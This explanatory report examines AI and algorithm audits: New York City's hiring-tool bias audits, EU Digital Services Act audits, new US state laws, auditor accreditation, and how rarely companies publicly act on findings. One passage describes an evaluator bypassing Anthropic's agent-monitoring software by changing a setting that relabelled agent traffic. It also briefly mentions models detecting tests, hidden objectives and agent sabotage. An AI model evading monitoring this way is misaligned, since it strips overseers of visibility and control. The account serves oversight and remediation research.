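In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had published an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of work.

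It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as one of three things:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same hiring software. The first gives the software's score 40% of the weight, work experience 35% and an interview 25%. This employer needs an audit because the score counts more than any other factor. The second gives the score 30% and experience 45%, so it doesn't need one, even though the software could be just as biased. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the factors.

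Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have chosen not to publish an unflattering audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City.

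The 14 published audits therefore aren't enough to calculate a compliance rate. The rate would be 100% if only 14 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but 10% if 140 did. The city could have avoided this problem by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement of what it uses and why it does or doesn't need an audit.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This approach was unlikely to work well because applicants rarely know that software contributed to their rejection, let alone how much it influenced the decision.

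In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same cases and found at least 17 potential problems.

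The word "potential" matters because nobody had ruled on those cases. But the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged its limited technical expertise. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools.

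### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 known auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

This result is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

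Both samples probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. An employer that publishes a low ratio may be sued, but it can avoid publishing by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it. The law's fines, at up to $1,500 per violation per day, are small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

Missing data are a bigger problem for the published figures. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

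$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and another 300 applicants didn't give their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.69. If all 300 were women and the tool selected them, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The calculation assumes the worst case for every group, which can't be true of all of them at once. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios that employers present as audit results.

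Some audits provided almost no evidence of how a tool treated real people. The city lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and about 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores will show little bias even if the tool is biased. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

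Auditors didn't agree on how to calculate the ratio, although its definition was one of the few things the city specified. That definition compares each group with the most-selected group, so the ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide what access to seek, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

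Most of these audits failed because they were too narrow, and in many cases the law made them narrow. An auditor could follow every rule and still not learn whether a particular employer's use of a tool was discriminatory.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as handling complaints properly and reducing "systemic risks" like the spread of illegal content. Smaller platforms do not need an audit (Zornetta, 2026).

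Much of this concerns AI, because recommender systems determine what people see on these platforms. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission also added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026. Platforms listed in 2024 generally published their first audits in late 2025, so a public audit of ChatGPT is probably about a year away.

For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, compares the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

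| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the individual ones because failing a single duty normally makes the overall opinion negative. Almost all companies fail overall, so the overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing them.

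The three kinds of opinion add up to 100%, so the figures seem to leave out every duty on which the auditor gave no opinion. The apparent improvement could therefore also arise if auditors stopped giving opinions on duties that companies were failing.

In the first round of DSA audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them. EY reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence that EY had not seen. Any auditor could give that reason, since someone else might always know more. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the Act that allows this, and notes that EY described Facebook as fully cooperative. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suggests that the auditors were worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

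That worry is understandable, but it leaves the public with no independent opinion on the duties regulators care about most. In the first round, four of the 19 services received no opinion on systemic risk for this reason.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on the duties under investigation, some of them negative. For example, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected systemic risks. X declined to act on FTI's recommendations about those risks, then hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no opinion on the duties the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG's analysis, X received no negative opinions on individual duties that year, although the overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

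The Act allows companies to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for doing so. Still, randomly assigning auditors would remove this kind of pressure. Not every auditor gives in to it. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the latest round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people to less safe alternatives, but FTI rejected that argument.

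**The company wrote some of the standards.** The Act uses many vague terms, such as "timely" and "frequently". Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. EY stated in its audit report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Meta decided that a "timely" response to some complaints meant 72 hours, and that users "frequently" post illegal content once they reach seven violations in a year. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts such definitions is checking whether the company follows its own reading of the law.

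He is right that this weakens the audit. Stricter auditors would have to make legal judgements that a court might reject, and their judgements would differ. The Commission could reduce both problems by defining more of the terms itself. It did this for the protection of minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with its guidelines.

In its report on YouTube, EY states that it expresses no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. The auditors looked at some code and documents, but a positive opinion does not mean that they approved YouTube's recommendations.

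*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested the same duties in the first round of audits. One duty bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY wrote that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure and didn't explain how it had checked. For Facebook, EY accepted the age a user typed in as reasonably certain. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 would count as an adult, and an audit that relies on the typed age could not find the error.

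KPMG's candour seems to have counted against its client, TikTok. KPMG admitted that it couldn't get enough evidence to confirm that TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the year, and it gave a negative conclusion. The other platforms' auditors faced much the same difficulty but didn't mention it, and they gave positive conclusions.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports. The confidential versions may describe better tests, and auditors may have improved since. KPMG found that no platform received a negative opinion on its recommender duties in the second round, which could reflect either better compliance or easy tests. An auditor could find out by creating accounts that behave like teenagers and recording which advertisements and videos they receive. Solarova and colleagues propose this method, which works without the platform's cooperation.

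### Laws and voluntary commitments

In the United States, most of the new rules on auditing frontier AI come from the states. The table separates rules that require an audit, rules about auditors, and promises.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require an independent audit? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Yes, every year for covered hiring tools |
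| EU Digital Services Act | In force; first audits published in 2024 | Yes, every year for the largest platforms and search engines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Yes, every year for frontier developers |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | No; they deal with standards and registration for auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | No; it orders a study of licensing for auditors |
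| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Only for some high-risk systems |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies promise to hire an auditor |

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the state laws. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped to shape some of them. Illinois's SB 315 is the most demanding. It requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an independent audit each year, whereas under California's SB 53 developers review their own frameworks. SB 315 also sets rules on what the auditor can see, how long to keep the results and what to publish.

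Two new California laws regulate AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has no licensing system yet, but it has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors. If the commission does so, legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

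These laws could easily work poorly together. An auditor hired to meet Illinois's requirement may need to register in California if the developer is based there, and later get a licence in Virginia. If the states adopt different standards, a developer might need several audits of the same safeguards. If they accept each other's auditors, the weakest state's standard could become the standard for all of them.

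Other states have so far not followed New York City in requiring bias audits of hiring software. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires notices to employees but no bias audit. Unlike Local Law 144, the Illinois ban makes the discriminatory result itself unlawful. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027. According to National Law Review, Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues, which gives employers a reason to test even without a duty to do so.

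### Where the EU AI Act accepts self-assessment

The EU AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does this assessment itself rather than having an outside body do it.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
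| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies approved EU standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the first row describes a first-party review followed by a declaration. The provider has to cover much more than a New York bias audit does, including the quality of the training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. But no independent party has to check the work before the product goes on sale, so a hiring tool could need an independent audit in New York City and not in Paris. Authorities can ask for the documents later.

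A provider may also decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow clerical task. Employers in New York have similar discretion. Unlike them, the provider must document its reasoning and can't exempt a system that profiles people. Most tools that score job applicants would probably count as profiling.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so there are no results to study yet.

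The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate the models and reduce serious risks, but the Act doesn't require an independent audit. The voluntary code of practice asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer can't find anyone qualified. The second exception may matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators.

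### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. The accord gave no dates. In December the administration published deadlines, which Stan lists:

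- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor under contract, and a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review that ends in 2028. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors might test against. But an auditor hired early can ask the company to keep records that it might otherwise delete.

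Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design its safety controls. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gaps are real. It is also unclear whether an evaluator such as METR, which takes no fees from AI companies, would count as an auditor that a company had "hired".

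### How an auditor qualifies

Existing audit laws set more requirements for an auditor's independence than for their skill. Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result, but doesn't require a licence, an exam or experience with hiring software.

The DSA is stricter. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor must also have proven expertise in risk management and the technical ability to audit algorithms. No official exam tests these skills, and the statements about algorithms in the first round of audit reports suggest that the requirement had little effect.

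Accreditation is a more systematic way to check competence. For AI, it currently involves three layers:

1. A company sets up a system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and named people in charge. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes what this should contain.
2. A certification firm audits the company against that standard and issues a certificate.
3. An accreditation body, usually one for each country, assesses the certification firm. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what such a firm needs, including auditors who understand AI and enough time for each audit.

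ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that audit and certify how companies manage AI. It is useful because a firm that is good at certifying factories may know nothing about machine learning. But a well-managed company can still have a faulty model. A hospital with an excellent AI committee could have been certified while it used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases. Accreditation under this standard is therefore weak evidence that an audit firm could find a hidden objective or a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

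Many of the people best able to test frontier models work for research groups with no accreditation. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms understand controls and evidence, but neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything. A sensible rule would accredit auditors for particular tasks. One firm might qualify to test hiring tools for bias, and another to look for sabotage by AI agents.

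Registration, as in California, is a weaker check unless the state tests applicants before it adds them to the register. It mainly lets the state and the public know who the auditors are, and the state could remove one who behaved badly. In Gujarat, though, the threat of losing their certification did not stop auditors from filing false reports.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that automates much of the work of getting security and privacy certificates. In 2026 an anonymous accuser alleged that some of its customers had received unreliable reports, with conclusions prepared before an auditor had examined the evidence. Delve denied the accusations and said independent auditors issued the final reports.

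An anonymous accusation and a company's denial don't establish whether any particular report was false. The dispute was also about certifying companies' security practices, so it isn't evidence of how well anyone tests AI models. To settle it, an investigator would need to repeat some of the checks and examine reliably dated working papers to see whether the auditors looked at the evidence before reaching their conclusions. The same wording in many reports would be suspicious, but it wouldn't be enough to prove the accusation because auditors often use templates.

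Delve's defence depends on how much work the independent auditors did. If software collects the evidence, drafts the findings and suggests a conclusion, an auditor can sign the report after doing very little. If that auditor is licensed and has no stake in the result, neither a register nor a conflict-of-interest form would reveal how little they did.

### A regulator for AI auditors

Somebody has to review finished audits to catch this. In finance, the PCAOB inspects a sample of the audits done by the firms it registers. It also sets standards and can punish bad work. Some researchers have proposed a similar body for AI auditors, and Virginia's study could lead to a state version.

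Such a regulator would need the power to see confidential working papers, because an inspector can't tell a careful audit from a careless one by reading only the published report. It would also need staff who can repeat technical tests, and they would be hard to hire away from AI companies and auditors. New York City's experience suggests that these details matter more than the formal powers. The city had a law, an enforcement agency and experts at another department, but according to the Comptroller, the agency missed most of the problems in the cases it checked.

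## Whether audit findings are published and acted on

Even a qualified, independent and closely supervised auditor may make no difference if the company ignores the report. Finding a fault helps only if someone fixes it and someone else checks that the fix works.

### From finding to correction

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get around the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one weakness that METR found. The software monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring.

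A finding like this should go through five steps:

1. The evaluator reports it to people who can fix it, with enough detail for them to reproduce it.
2. The company replies. It either says who will deal with the fault and by when, or explains why it won't act.
3. Engineers fix the fault.
4. The evaluator tests the system again.
5. The evaluator or the company publishes the finding, the fix and the result of the retest.

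Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that researchers who have no contract with a developer lack legal protection and an established way to report flaws. Many therefore report nothing, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research and a coordination centre that would send each report to every company affected.

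If the company doesn't reply, outsiders can't tell whether it disputes the finding or is neglecting it. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee responsible for the response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if that failed.

The retest is easy to skip or do badly. If Anthropic's engineers had blocked only the one setting that METR changed, METR could have repeated its original trick, seen it fail and missed a second setting with the same effect. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want the company to document its fix, and the evaluator to retest it and check for regressions, which are new faults that a fix introduces. For example, monitoring all traffic might produce so many alerts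 that staff stop reading them.

Without a public record of a weakness, other developers don't learn to look for it, and customers can't tell whether they need an update. Many healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model years after the company replaced it.

### How often companies respond in public

In a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors measured how companies responded to audit findings. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, dated March 2023 to August 2026 and written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

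The researchers then narrowed these to 211 findings that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each also had to describe a possible safety hazard as developers' own safety frameworks define it. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

Some of the 909 findings that dropped out may have been evidence of harms that developers' frameworks don't cover. Those frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so the study can't show how companies respond to evidence of other problems, such as bias in a hiring tool.

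For each of the 179 significant findings, the researchers looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%).

Governments did little more. The researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

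### Could companies be fixing faults quietly?

The main objection to the 86% figure is that it would count a company as not responding if it fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement may attract attackers, journalists or lawsuits. A developer may also fix a fault while training its next model and never connect the improvement to a particular report.

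*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, acknowledges that it probably underestimates what companies do about those risks, because it relies on public documents. Its researchers contacted 178 companies to let them correct the record. They also point out that a company that acknowledges a risk hasn't necessarily done anything effective about it, so public documents can also make a company look better than it is.

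If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they responded properly to 102 of the 179, or 57%. For the true figure to reach 90%, they would need to have quietly dealt with 136 of the 154. That seems unlikely, but the study can't rule it out.

Other features of the count could also make the share without a response too high or too low. Whether a mitigation is "proportionate" is partly a matter of judgement, and if the researchers were too strict in 20 cases, the correct figure would be 75% rather than 86%. Some findings may have been false alarms, which companies would be right not to act on, and companies had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared. On the other hand, the researchers counted a documented response even if nobody had checked that it worked.

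The study also covers only published findings. Evaluators report other findings to companies privately, and outsiders don't know how many of those lead to fixes.

The Belfer Center figures therefore support the claim that, for most serious published findings, outsiders can't confirm that the company took proportionate action. They don't establish that companies ignore 86% of serious findings. A company that fixes a fault quietly also usually forgoes a public retest, so its customers have to trust that the fix works. Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing a line or two on each of the 154 findings.

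### What happened when auditors named face-analysis companies

Retesting a product can show whether a company acted on an audit, without relying on the company's announcements. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They tested the products on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

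*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Overall error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
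| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Within seven months of the Gender Shades audit, the three companies it named, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, had all released new versions of their gender classification systems. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the audit had not covered, had an error rate for the same group in August 2018 that was close to Megvii's and IBM's original rates.

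This is good evidence, independent of the companies' own announcements, that the named products improved, but weaker evidence that being named caused the improvement. The auditors didn't test Amazon's and Kairos's products in the first audit, so those may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The auditors also compared only five companies and didn't choose them at random, so other differences between the companies could explain the gap. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so some of the gain may not carry over to other pictures. Still, it seems unlikely that all three were already about to make improvements this large.

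Publicity may also have worked unusually well in this case, because the fault was embarrassing and easy to measure, and the companies could reduce it with a better model. A finding that a frontier model may recognise when it is being tested is much harder to express as a single number, and the model's developer may not know how to fix the problem.

### What a usable report contains

Readers can judge a finding, or a clean result, only if they know how the auditor reached it. The table uses invented details to show what the hypothetical online lender's inference auditor might have written.

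| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 2 of the lending model. We did not test the website or its application form. |
| Access | We sent applications directly to the model and read its scores. We did not see the weights. |
| Time | Two auditors worked for ten days in April 2026. |
| Methods | We sent 3,000 complete applications, chosen at random, and compared the scores with those from a reference copy. All of them matched. |
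| Conflicts of interest | The lender paid us $80,000. We also advised it on data security in 2024. |
| Redactions | The lender removed the list of model inputs. This does not affect our conclusion. |
| Confidence | We are 95% confident that the model gives a wrong score to fewer than 1 in 1,000 complete applications. |
| Expiry | This conclusion lapses if the lender retrains the model, or after 12 months. |

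Readers would have learned from the first row that nobody had tested the form, which is where the lender's fault was. The seventh row is much more useful than a statement that the model "performs accurately", because readers can see that the result applies only to complete applications. Kalkar and colleagues would add the system's permitted uses, the people it may affect and who makes the final decision.

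### What published evaluations leave out

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, turned requirements like these into a checklist. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of an existing report. It covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

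Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations.

Staufer and colleagues based the checklist on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with ten experts. They used it to score 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The average score was 0.86. The table shows how many reports gave at least some information.

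| Information | Reports that included it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Auditors' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power or time | 7 |
| Whether anyone checked the report's quality before publication | 4 |
| Auditors' background | 3 |
| Selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| When the findings expire | 0 |

Only three of the 20 reports covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. All three came from developers, and they tended to describe the people who took part in comparison tests rather than the main evaluation team. The seven reports from outside evaluators scored nothing on this item, although readers most need to know about fees and personal ties when an evaluator claims to be independent.

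The scores measure how much a report disclosed, not the quality of the work. A team that openly explained why nobody had reviewed its report would get full marks for review. A dishonest auditor could also complete every item on the checklist with false statements. The checklist would still help, because a false statement about fees is easier to expose and punish than silence. The sample is also old, and METR's 2026 reports disclose far more about its access, funding and personal ties.

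Rules and company policies have done little to fill these gaps. Of 21 governance documents Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosing how auditors were chosen or paid, and only two called for disclosing the auditors' access and resources.

The public often never sees an outside evaluator's own report. Brundage and colleagues found that results usually appear in system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. They found that these cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and they cite analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting has declined.

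A developer that writes the public account of an audit can also decide how serious the findings look. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers of Google DeepMind's models chose their own methods, but company staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Staff may have good reasons for rating a result differently from the tester, and readers could judge those reasons if they saw both ratings.

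### Security, trade secrets and the right to block a report

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. If an evaluator discovers how to make a model help with a biological weapon, an attacker could use the prompts. A summary of discussions among evaluators from the UK AI Security Institute leaves open how much they should reveal about their methods, because detail that helps other scientists check a result may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

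Evaluators can usually publish the existence of a fault, its severity and whether the company has fixed it, while withholding the exact method. They can also delay publishing the method, as security researchers often do when they give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw. A delay works less well for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't repair copies that people already have. Evaluators may need to withhold the method for much longer, but the people running those copies still need a warning.

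Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding a finding, since a report can usually describe a fault without explaining how the company built the model. It is harder to publish the evidence without revealing those secrets. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November assessment of Anthropic's research, and its report on the Hugging Face attack also contained redactions.

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with the evidence. Stating only that a review took place can mislead, because people may take a company's participation as a sign that it passed. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could correct factual errors and redact narrow categories of sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the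 conclusions.

Evaluators should also mark each redaction, since doing so reveals very little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking every omission, so readers couldn't tell which conclusions were missing part of their support.

Letting a company block a whole report does more damage than letting it redact parts. Suppose ten companies are reviewed and five of the reviews go badly. If four of those five companies block publication, the public sees six reports, only one of them bad. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which a company could block the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers would then see that four reviews had no published results and could draw their own conclusions. This might persuade more companies to take part, but Charnock and colleagues ultimately want guarantees that developers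 can't block findings.

None of the commitments Stan lists from the White House accord requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

When full publication is too risky, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests giving the detailed methods and results to government agencies, which could verify them independently. This would be better than asking the public to trust a redacted summary, if the agency has staff who can repeat the tests. The agency also needs the power to order a fix, or the company could ignore its conclusions as easily as the evaluator's.
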